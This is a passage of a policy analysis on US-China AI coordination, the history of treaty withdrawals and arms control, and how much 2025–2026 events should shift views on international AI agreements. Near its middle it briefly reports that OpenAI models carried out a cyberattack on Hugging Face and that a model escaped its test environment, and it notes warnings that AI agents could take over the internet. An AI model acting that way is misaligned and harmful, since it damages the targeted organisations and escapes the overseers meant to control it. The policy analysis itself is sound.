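Analysts have linked this concern to Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists on Chinese technology, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote that the release seemed to have created at least part of the momentum for AI talks before the Beijing summit. She wrote that the model's abilities had turned an abstract conversation about AI governance into one about weaknesses in computer networks. Triolo wrote in the same forum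 that Mythos had sharpened concern in both capitals about cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

Lee also described a change in how Chinese officials viewed Mythos. At first they suspected it was American hype, or a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thought this gave China an incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. These are informed inferences about officials' thinking, and neither government has confirmed them.

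The administration's actions at home are stronger evidence that it had become more worried. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner reported that officials were responding to a hacking incident linked to China. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

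OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

In February 2025, Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that restricting AI would paralyze a promising technology. Sixteen months later, the same administration took two leading American models off the market. This hurt an American company and helped its competitors, so it is stronger evidence of alarm than a speech. It supports the threat-driven reading, in which the same leaders will consider stricter measures when they see more danger.

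The June measures cannot have caused the Beijing agreement, which came a month earlier. Concern about hacking and powerful new models probably led to both. The measures also fit the structural reading, because the government used its power to stop a suspected leak to a rival rather than to negotiate mutual restraint. Officials who feared the technology decided to control American models without involving China.

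The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that public attention to AI risk rose sharply in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Bessent's talks had been in preparation since at least July, so public concern does not explain why they began. It may help to explain why Trump spoke more warmly about guardrails in November than in September, though no official has said that it did.

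Polling may also have encouraged the administration. The America First Policy Institute's *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* cites a survey in which 77 percent supported a deal with China to keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and 9 percent opposed it. The institute is a think tank that supports Trump, and few people would object to stopping terrorists. The question did not mention inspections of American data centers or limits on American companies, so the result is weak evidence of support for a binding agreement. It does suggest a president could sign a narrow deal with Beijing with little risk of losing voters.

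The Washington Examiner reported that by July members of Congress were also discussing mandatory safety standards, while the administration preferred to negotiate voluntary ones with companies. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. If the White House wanted to head off strict legislation, it might find modest guardrails with China useful, but this is conjecture.

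Trade explains the form of the talks better than any of these domestic pressures. Bessent, Greer, He and Li were also negotiating tariffs and supplies of rare earths, metals needed for many high-technology products. The two governments had agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, which later worked on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Both governments wanted to preserve a tariff truce due to expire on 10 November. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* suggests that Beijing hoped to extend the truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls.

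An AI dialogue suited both governments. It gave them something to announce at each summit and required little of them, with no concessions on chips or rare earths. Trump and Xi might have agreed to it for the sake of stable trade even if they had not been especially worried about AI. But that motive does not explain why Bessent's proposals included testing models before release, since negotiators who only wanted a friendly headline did not need to raise it.

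The two motives may soon become easier to tell apart. At the Washington summit, the leaders extended the tariff truce by two months, to January 2027. They expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If officials still staff the incident channel and keep meeting about AI even if trade relations deteriorate after that, they probably value the dialogue for its own sake.

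## What earlier withdrawals from international agreements show

Governments have withdrawn from international organizations hundreds of times, and about half later rejoined. This suggests the American retreat on AI could reverse, but the figure is for organizations with budgets and permanent staff. The history of weapons agreements, which more closely resemble a binding limit on frontier AI, is less encouraging.

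### How often countries leave and return

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no increase in recent years. They searched news reports and archives for departures from 534 organizations, each with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. About half of the countries that withdrew later rejoined. The true share may be slightly higher, because countries that left shortly before 2022 have had little time to rejoin.

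States can take a long time to rejoin organizations they have left. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) lists 12 organizations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011, six of which it rejoined.

| Organization | US announced withdrawal | US returned | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization | 1975 | 1980 | 5 |
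| INTERPOL | 1950 | 1958 | 8 |
| International Coffee Organization | 1993 | 2005 | 12 |
| International Exhibitions Bureau | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |
| UNESCO | 1983 | 2003 | 20 |
| International Council for the Exploration of the Sea | 1919 | 1971 | 52 |

The median gap between withdrawal and return is 14 years, more than three presidential terms. Economically powerful states returned in 53 of 108 cases, about the same rate as other states.

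A country is more likely to leave an international organization when its preferences have moved away from those of the other members, which the researchers measure mainly by votes at the UN, or when it is losing power relative to others and so can bargain better now than later. Populist and nationalist governments have not left at a higher rate. Vabulas told Khan (2025), in *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”*, that the United States currently has both diverging preferences and declining relative power. Declining power fits AI poorly, though, since American companies lead the field and a country that expects to stay ahead can wait to bargain.

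Most withdrawals are a form of bargaining. On the politics website Good Authority, the same two researchers wrote that two-thirds of countries that withdrew wanted to negotiate some change. Many more countries threaten to leave but stay. In 2018 President Trump threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail. He dropped the threat after winning lower costs for the United States.

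Countries that leave an international organization come back when it reforms, when their domestic politics change, or when leaving harms them more than they expected. South Africa rejoined the UN's food agency in 1993 as apartheid was ending, although the agency had not reformed. Reform alone may not bring a country back. The UN's industrial development agency lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in the mid-1990s. It cut staff, restructured and tried to win back the United States, which never returned.

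Countries that leave an international organization also face consequences outside it. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that firms that rate political risk tend to downgrade these countries, and that other governments sign fewer treaties with them. They also win fewer temporary seats on the UN Security Council, though this doesn't affect the United States, which has a permanent seat.

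The United States has often withdrawn support from international projects, under Trump and other presidents. Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* records more than 160 cases since 1945, involving both agreements and organizations, and shows that they were not confined to presidents who preferred to act alone.

Even so, 2026 was unusual. In January Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. Only six are formal organizations by the researchers' definition, but the country had never before left more than two of those in a year. In September it also left a European anti-corruption panel, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026).

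### UNESCO and the Paris climate agreement

The United States has given notice to leave UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, three times. President Ronald Reagan's administration first gave notice in December 1983, complaining of mismanagement and uncontrolled spending, and the country left a year later. UNESCO then reformed its management. The United States did not rejoin during the two terms of Bill Clinton, a Democrat, but did in 2003 under George W. Bush, a Republican. Bush cited the reforms, but his administration also wanted international support for the Iraq war and its campaign against terrorism.

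The second US withdrawal from UNESCO began, in a sense, under President Obama, a Democrat. UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, and his administration stopped paying dues, as American law required. The first Trump administration left at the end of 2018, citing bias against Israel. The United States rejoined under President Biden in 2023 and agreed to pay an estimated $619 million in arrears, Artnet News reported.

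AI was one of the reasons the United States rejoined UNESCO. American officials worried that China was filling the gap they had left, notably in setting standards for AI (Charlton, 2023, *US decides to rejoin UNESCO and pay back dues*). Secretary of State Antony Blinken told a Senate committee that UNESCO was working on "rules, norms and standards for artificial intelligence" and that the United States wanted to be there, Smithsonian Magazine reported. China voted against readmitting it. Competition with China, which skeptics treat as an obstacle to cooperation, had helped bring the United States back into an international body.

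Two years later the second Trump administration gave notice again, objecting to Palestine's membership and to what it called a "globalist, ideological agenda" for development. The withdrawal takes effect at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025), so the United States was still a member in early December. A government can generally revoke such a notice until it takes effect, as the international law site Völkerrechtsblog explains, but after that it has to rejoin.

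Each absence has left the United States with less influence on its return. By 2020 China was the largest contributor to UNESCO's regular budget. Cottiero and Haggard (2025), in *Here We Go Again*, report that the American share of the agency's overall budget had fallen to 8 percent, and that China can now take the lead on standards for AI in education.

US membership in the 2015 Paris climate agreement has followed changes of government more closely. Each country sets its own target for cutting emissions under the agreement. President Obama accepted it in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, saying it put the country at a "permanent disadvantage", but the agreement's rules delayed the exit until 4 November 2020. Biden applied to rejoin when he took office, and the United States became a member again on 19 February 2021, after 107 days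 outside. Trump ordered a second exit on the first day of his second term, and it took effect in January 2026.

The Paris Agreement offers the strongest support for the view that withdrawals follow the political cycle, but it also shows why a quick return may be worth little. The United States was formally absent for less than four months the first time, yet its government had spent most of four years opposing the agreement's aims. Obama could join without the Senate, which also made it easy for Trump to leave.

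IDDRI, a French policy institute, found in 2026 that no other country had yet followed the United States out. Departures by powerful states do sometimes spread. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight countries followed within five years. But few countries have followed the United States on AI either, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against the UN's scientific panel.

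The United States may find it harder to rejoin the Paris agreement next time. Trump's list of 66 bodies to leave includes the 1992 UN climate convention, and only members of the convention can belong to the Paris agreement. If the United States leaves both, a later president will have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether that would take a new two-thirds vote in the Senate.

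### Nuclear weapons after the Baruch Plan

Nuclear arms control began with a failed proposal. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch asked the UN to create an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines. Its inspectors would be able to enter any country, and no permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

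The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy atomic bombs before setting up controls, and it refused to give up its veto. It believed the Baruch Plan would preserve the American monopoly while inspectors examined Soviet industry. A UN commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

The delay allowed nuclear arsenals to grow. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, and by 1962 the two countries had more than 28,000 warheads, most of them American. No later agreement came close to putting atomic energy under international ownership.

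The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 changed what the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to sign. During the crisis, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline. Their memorandum specified the cable's route and a backup radio circuit, whereas the planned US-China incident channel has no published procedures.

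In August 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. A treaty that also bans underground tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force.

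The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members gave up the right to acquire them and accepted inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union did not limit their long-range missiles until May 1972, 26 years after Baruch's proposal.

Fear of war clearly helped produce agreement, as the threat-driven reading predicts. But the first agreements after the crisis required no inspectors and left both arsenals intact, so even a fairly pessimistic skeptic would expect rivals to accept them.

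### The biological weapons protocol

Alarm doesn't always bring a government back to an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it while running a large secret weapons program, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would require countries to declare relevant laboratories and factories and allow visits to them.

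The negotiations collapsed after the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations on 25 July 2001 that the United States could not support the draft. He said it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets about biological defenses and companies' confidential information.

That autumn someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and news organizations, and five people died. The Bush administration did not reconsider after the attacks, and in December 2001 it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. In 2009, after the presidency had changed parties, the Obama administration also said it would not revive the talks on a protocol.

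Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 2022 to discuss verification again, and in September 2025 Trump proposed using AI for it. The convention still has no inspectors. The harm from this delay is hard to measure because, without inspections, nobody knows which countries have cheated.

This precedent is worrying for AI because data centers that train frontier models, like biological laboratories, have both civilian and military uses, and inspectors could learn valuable commercial secrets from them. However, a very large data center is much easier to find than a small laboratory, so AI inspectors might need less access to private premises.

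### The end of US-Russian nuclear limits

The treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear forces disappeared one at a time over 24 years.

| Treaty | How it ended | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | US left in June 2002 | US wanted defenses against missiles from smaller hostile states |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | US left in August 2019 | US accused Russia of deploying a banned missile |
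| New START (2010) | Russia suspended participation in February 2023; treaty expired on 5 February 2026 | Russia cited American support for Ukraine |

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors stopped their visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. When the treaty expired, the two governments had no replacement ready.

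The 2020 election kept New START in force. The Trump administration had failed to reach a deal to extend the treaty, and Biden agreed to a five-year extension in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. But new presidents did not bring back treaties that had already ended. Obama did not restore the limits on missile defense, and Biden did not restore the ban on intermediate-range missiles.

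Leaving an arms control treaty is harder to reverse than leaving UNESCO, partly because a country that leaves can start building the weapons the treaty banned. Sixteen days after leaving the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited. To return to such a treaty, a country would have to scrap the weapons it had built in the meantime and trust a rival to do the same. To rejoin UNESCO, the United States only had to send a letter, win a vote and pay some money.

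### How well the comparison fits AI

The finding that half of countries return doesn't apply directly to the AI summits. According to Good Authority, the researchers left out informal groups such as the G7, treaties without a headquarters such as New START, and the Paris climate agreement. The same criteria would exclude the AI summits. Vabulas told Khan that countries everywhere increasingly prefer informal groups because they are reluctant to sign treaties, so AI is typical of recent diplomacy in this respect.

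The United States also had very little to withdraw from. It never renounced the Bletchley or Seoul declarations, and it lost no seat or vote by refusing to sign in Paris. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

If we treat that as a return, it was faster than any in the table above. But the terms had moved toward the American position, which a count of signatures would not show, so this case resembles the postal dispute more than the 2023 return to UNESCO.

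A permanent organization can also keep working until an absent member returns. UNESCO kept its staff and programs during the 19 years that the United States was away after 1984. The AI summits have a new host each time, and no standing body was responsible for the risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul. The work could therefore lapse when France chose other subjects. The UN's scientific panel is more like UNESCO. It can keep publishing reports without American support, and a later administration could start supporting it without negotiating anything.

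In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expect most departing countries to return if past patterns hold, but warn that future exits may differ.

### Delay and the speed of AI

Even if governments return to an agreement they left, they may return too late. The United States first rejoined the Paris climate agreement almost four years after Trump announced its exit, and its second return to UNESCO came nearly six years after it announced it was leaving. After the Baruch Plan, the United States and the Soviet Union took 17 years to agree on a hotline.

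The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues can be used to estimate what such delays would mean for AI. It would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to about a third each year. If that continues, after four years, or one presidential term, a developer could match a run at the upper limit with one eighty-first of the computing. That is about 1.2 × 10^22 calculations, barely enough to trigger monitoring.

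The United States took a median of 14 years to return to agreements it had left. Over that time, the same trend would cut the computing needed by a factor of almost five million. The trend is unlikely to last that long, so the four-year figure is more useful.

A released AI model is also harder to eliminate than a missile. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the 1987 treaty, and inspectors watched them do it. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights while no agreement is in force, no later treaty can recover every copy.

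However, rapid progress in AI may alarm leaders sooner. Sixteen years passed between the failure of the Baruch Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, but only sixteen months passed between Vance's speech in Paris and the American restrictions of June 2026. Governments may therefore act on AI sooner than the historical intervals suggest, although the United States imposed the 2026 restrictions alone.

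Alarm also leads to an agreement only when the groundwork has been done. Negotiators finished the 1963 test ban in ten days in Moscow, but diplomats and scientists had been discussing how to detect tests since 1958, and the United States and Britain had proposed a draft of the partial ban in August 1962. In late 2026 American and Chinese officials had barely begun the equivalent work for AI.

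## How much these events should change a view on coordination

An event supports one of the three readings only if it was more likely under that reading than under the other two. Each reading accounts for most of the many setbacks from 2025 that coordination skeptics can cite. The events that best distinguish the readings came in 2026, when some governments changed course without changing leaders.

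### How the three readings fit the record

| Event | Structural | Political-cycle | Threat-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| France drops severe risks from its summit agenda (2024) | Well | Poorly | Well |
| US declines to sign in Paris (February 2025) | Partly | Well | Well |
| US votes against the UN's scientific panel (February 2026) | Poorly | Well | Partly |
| US forces two American models off the market (June 2026) | Partly | Poorly | Well |
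| US and China agree on a dialogue and an incident channel (2026) | Partly | Poorly | Well |
| Trump dismisses guardrails after a summer of AI incidents (September 2026) | Well | Well | Poorly |
| France sponsors the Paris Call (November 2026) | Partly | Poorly | Well |
| No binding limit on frontier AI by December 2026 | Well | Partly | Partly |

The political-cycle explanation is strongest for American conduct at the UN, where one administration sponsored the first resolution on AI and the next voted against a panel that placed no restrictions on anyone. It is weaker outside the United States. Keir Starmer's center-left Labour government wanted to pass AI legislation, yet it also declined to sign in Paris. If Britain was following Washington, the American election indirectly caused its refusal. But that cannot explain the conduct of France, which changed its agenda before the election and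 changed it back under the same French president. The United States also started talking to China without an election prompting it to do so.

Biden's record with China also counts against this reading. Singer (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* why the 2024 Geneva talks achieved so little. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. As a result, even an administration that favored safety cooperation got only a conversation. Biden did obtain Xi's pledge on nuclear weapons, after "a year of grinding diplomacy" according to the Center for a New American Security's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that Trump and Xi agreed on a broader principle about AI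 in war, AsiaOne reported. Both presidents reached narrow understandings with China, but no limit on frontier AI.

In February 2026 the United States and China both refused to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, although 35 other countries signed, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026). American politics cannot explain the Chinese refusal. American politicians don't divide neatly by party either. James Lankford, a Republican senator, told Semafor that he supported talks with China to reach "some kind of international agreement". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, feared that the talks would lead to intellectual property theft. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but the president still runs foreign policy, so this change will only partly test whether American politics explains the retreat.

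The best evidence for the threat-driven reading is the timing of the US-China talks. In May 2026 Singer cited models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, as a reason to put AI on the Beijing agenda. Singer thought the two countries could now talk seriously about extreme risks because China had begun to invest more in AI safety, so the concern was no longer one-sided. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* also linked Mythos to the return of AI safety to the bilateral agenda. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes an article in which Chinese authors cited Mythos, warned about loss of control, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the way to effective governance.

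The events of September 2026 are much harder to explain on this reading. In July, OpenAI models had carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei then called for slower development because he worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and asked the government to help with "international coordination". Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

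That same day, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Xi's visit. The visit produced little on AI beyond the dialogue and the incident channel. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) notes that AI executives attended the state dinner the same week OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models after one escaped its test environment. Prescott also cites a Politico report that the new hotline might amount to Scott Bessent and China's vice premier phoning each other in a crisis.

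A defender of the threat-driven reading can fairly reply that cooperation depends on what leaders believe, and Trump had just called fears of extinction a hoax. But anyone who infers leaders' fears from their actions can make the reading fit every outcome, so a proper test needs separate evidence of alarm. That evidence supports the reading for hackers and terrorists, whom American officials had worried about publicly for months and then discussed with China. It gives less support for loss of control, because the loudest American warnings came from companies and the president rejected them.

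Better relations between the two governments might also have produced the AI talks, even if neither government had become more alarmed. One contributor to NOTUS's *What Will Be the Main Long-Term Impact of the Trump-Xi Summit?* thought Washington had in effect agreed in Beijing to extend a détente. If so, the talks are weaker evidence for the threat-driven reading than their timing suggests.

The structural reading best explains the absence of binding limits. The American defense think tank NIPP (2026) called it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because countries are competing over industrial inputs such as chips and talent. It added that China is behind in several critical areas and so gains most if everyone else slows down. That argument would apply under any American president.

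The readings also overlap. NCAFP (2026), a New York foreign policy group, judged that Beijing would not offer enough for a major deal because it expected Washington to return to competition eventually. If so, Washington's policy changes are themselves a lasting obstacle, even when the current president wants to cooperate.

### An example with numbers

Probabilities make it easier to see how much the evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose a person starts with no preference among the three readings and gives each a probability of one-third. They then estimate how likely the events would have been if each reading were true. These estimates are called likelihoods, and the ones below are invented to show the method.

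| | Structural | Political-cycle | Threat-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of the 2025 retreat | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood of the 2026 US-China steps | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The two likelihoods multiplied | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Final probability | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

The retreat has a high likelihood under every reading, because rivalry, a new American government, and leaders who saw little danger in early 2025 could each have led to it. The 2026 steps have a low likelihood under the political-cycle reading because the same American government took them. Since the readings start with equal probabilities, the final probability of each is the product of its likelihoods divided by the sum of all three products, 0.79.

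After 2025 alone, the structural reading would have had a probability of 0.39, the political-cycle reading 0.35 and the threat-driven reading 0.26, so the retreat should have moved this person only slightly toward the skeptics. The 2026 steps then made the threat-driven reading the most probable by a small margin. If the person lowered the likelihood of the 2026 events under that reading from 0.6 to 0.45 because of September's inaction, the threat-driven and structural readings would be tied.

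The result also depends on what "coordination" means. The 2026 talks count against the claim that rivals will not cooperate on AI at all. But many skeptics claim only that rivals will never accept binding limits, and talks without limits are likely if they are right. On this narrower claim, the structural reading's likelihood for 2026 should be higher, say 0.6. Its final probability then rises to about 0.51, with the threat-driven reading at 0.34 and the political-cycle reading at 0.15.

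The same two years thus support different conclusions depending on how coordination is defined. Scher and colleagues want a treaty that stops the development of superintelligence, and by their standard governments have made almost no progress. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices without negotiation, and could reasonably consider 2026 a decent start.

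### Five refusals by one government

In the example, the 2025 retreat favors the structural reading over the threat-driven one by 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5 to 1. Splitting the retreat into separate events can make this evidence look much stronger. The Trump administration declined to sign in Paris, dropped "safety" from its institute's name, dissociated itself from parts of a UN resolution, rejected global governance at the Security Council and later voted against the scientific panel. If each of these five events counted separately at 1.5 to 1, the combined odds would be 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1, and someone who began with even odds would end up 88 percent confident in the structural reading.

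That calculation assumes the five events are independent, but one administration made all five decisions. Once it had taken its position in Paris, the other decisions became more likely whichever reading is correct. In the extreme case, where a single policy choice produced all five, the odds remain 1.5 to 1 and the person should be only 60 percent confident. The French change of agenda is better evidence than a fourth or fifth American refusal because a different government made it.

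In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann report experiments in which many people failed to adjust for overlap between their sources and so counted the same information more than once. They give the news media as a prime example. A reader may therefore count dozens of articles about one American speech as separate pieces of evidence.

Optimists should be just as careful about drawing conclusions from 2026, because the meetings in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen involved the same two leaders and grew out of one improvement in relations. The writers who credited Mythos with reviving the talks were also reacting to much the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

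Refusals also attract more attention than routine cooperation. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, *Fortune*, 2026) described officials from both countries discussing AI safeguards while Trump publicly rejected them. Someone who followed only his speeches would have missed these talks. It is fairer to list the occasions when a government could have cooperated and count how often it did and how often it refused. Britain declined to sign one text at the Paris summit but signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, which few people who cite the refusal mention.

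The number of signatures on a summit declaration is a poor measure of safety. By that measure, the American endorsement in New Delhi would be a recovery. The measure also excludes the British and American institutes' tests of unreleased models, which probably do more to reduce risk than any summit declaration.

### The skeptics' best reply

Skeptics can answer that they expected talks that set no limits. Before the Beijing summit, McGuire wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a dialogue might lay the foundation for later negotiations but that an effective agreement was "unattainable" under existing conditions. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, thought China would not accept real constraints while it believed it could catch up and did not fear punishment for cheating. This forecast had held up well by December 2026.

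The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* went further and urged Washington to hold talks but sign no agreement. It cited the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage of battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building freely, after the other members had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The institute argued that AI would be harder to control because inspectors have nothing like tonnage to measure.

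The naval treaty is a less discouraging example than the R Street Institute suggests. By the institute's own account, the treaty seemed to work for about a decade, which would be a very long time in AI. The institute is right that the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to what it can do, but proposed AI treaties rely on counting chips and computing power, which are easier to measure.

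A correct forecast also favors the skeptics only if their opponents forecast something else, and many did not. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, supported the dialogue in July but thought binding, enforceable agreements were "probably not possible right now". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which favors a treaty, described work toward one as very early and expected beliefs about AI risk to converge as the dangers became more apparent. The two sides disagree about what Washington and Beijing would do if both became seriously alarmed about the same danger, which has not yet happened.

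McGuire also treats the obstacles as something policy can change, and so does not consider an agreement impossible. McGuire estimated that tighter export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China might then welcome even modest constraints on American AI. This explains China's motive for an agreement better than Washington's, since a country two years ahead would have less reason to limit its own companies.

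The shortage of time is a more serious problem. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. McGuire noted that Washington and Moscow signed their first nuclear agreements nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and that China's leaders have never been through one like it. If Amodei's warning about the next 6 to 12 months is roughly right, a nine-month wait for an agreement after an incident could be too long.

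This is a good reason to act before a disaster. It does less to justify neglecting preparation, because governments that have already tracked their chips and agreed on tests could respond to one faster.

### What governments could lose while they wait

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines how governments might lose the ability to restrict AI development enough, even if they came to see further development as an unacceptable risk. Peter Barnett works at MIRI, which favors a halt, but the question matters to anyone who thinks leaders might change their minds.

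Barnett identifies 15 ways in which they could lose that ability and rates how easily each could be reversed.

| Reversibility | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 4 | Countries refuse international verification; AI companies gain political influence; governments fail to deter violations |
| Difficult to reverse | 6 | Governments lose track of chips; developers learn to train models across many small sites; society comes to depend on AI |
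| Almost impossible to reverse | 5 | Algorithms become more efficient; a developer trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

A country that refuses inspections can accept them later, so a diplomatic retreat can be undone. The lasting harm comes from any dangerous model developed in the meantime, because its owner may be unable to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but anyone who has the finished model can run it on a few. The largest openly released models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

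Better algorithms may also be weakening limits on computing faster than Scher and colleagues assumed. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Scher and colleagues used a factor of 3, at which an 81-fold fall takes four years. At a factor of 60, it would take about 13 months.

Barnett warns that governments may pass a point of no return without noticing. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before a company trains it. Barnett therefore recommends acting early and suggests steps that stop well short of a halt:

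- find existing stockpiles of AI chips, and require new chips to confirm their location in order to work;
- keep chip production concentrated in a few places;
- develop reliable ways to monitor what chips are doing;
- require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and protect whistleblowers;
- exchange information with other governments, such as the locations of major data centers.

Only the last step is mainly diplomatic. A single government could begin most of the others while international talks are stalled, but it would need allies to control chip production.

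Barnett calls the costs "relatively small" but puts no figure on them. Companies that want to own their chips would object to restrictions on sales to small buyers. Keeping chip production concentrated also means denying China the equipment to make its own chips. Chinese officials would see that as part of the race, which would make it harder for the two countries to build the trust that Barnett wants for inspections.

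The paper partly supports skeptics, since Barnett agrees that leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today. But it also undermines the idea that governments can safely postpone coordination until politics improve, because by then an agreement might no longer be enforceable, even if it is popular.

### Whether coordination should come first

Coordination skeptics who go straight from "governments retreated in 2025" to "work on something else" leave out a comparison with the alternatives. A problem's priority depends on how much good other work would do as well as on how difficult the problem is, so a difficult problem can still deserve to come first if the alternatives are worse.

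Two projects can be almost equally valuable even when one is six times as likely to succeed. In an invented example, a treaty with a 5 percent chance of removing half of the risk from AI has an expected benefit of 2.5 percent of that risk, and a domestic testing program with a 30 percent chance of removing a tenth has an expected benefit of 3 percent. Deciding where to send the next official or researcher also requires knowing how much that person would improve each project's chances.

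The main alternatives to coordination also have serious weaknesses. Scher and colleagues consider research on AI alignment too immature to rely on. Dasdan, who is pessimistic about treaties, thinks even successful safety research would not be enough by itself. It could make a race less dangerous, but well-behaved AI would still give an advantage to whoever built it first, and companies might skip safety checks when a rival was close to a breakthrough.

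Acting alone doesn't gain much time either. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else did. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that a joint pause could gain several times as much time as a pause by one country.

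The events of 2025 are evidence about how hard international coordination is, but they are no reason to expect alignment research to succeed or to rely on domestic institutions. National testing is politically fragile too, since CAISI lost two directors within months and had to pause its public reports.

Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", is a way to prioritize the work without settling the whole dispute. The United States and China would each reduce risks for the sake of their own security, whatever the other did, and the most important decisions would be domestic. Meanwhile, the two governments would exchange warnings and methods for testing models. Sheehan would share a technique even with a rival if it made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. American officials could not take China's promises at face value, but they could use detailed discussions to learn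 whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk.

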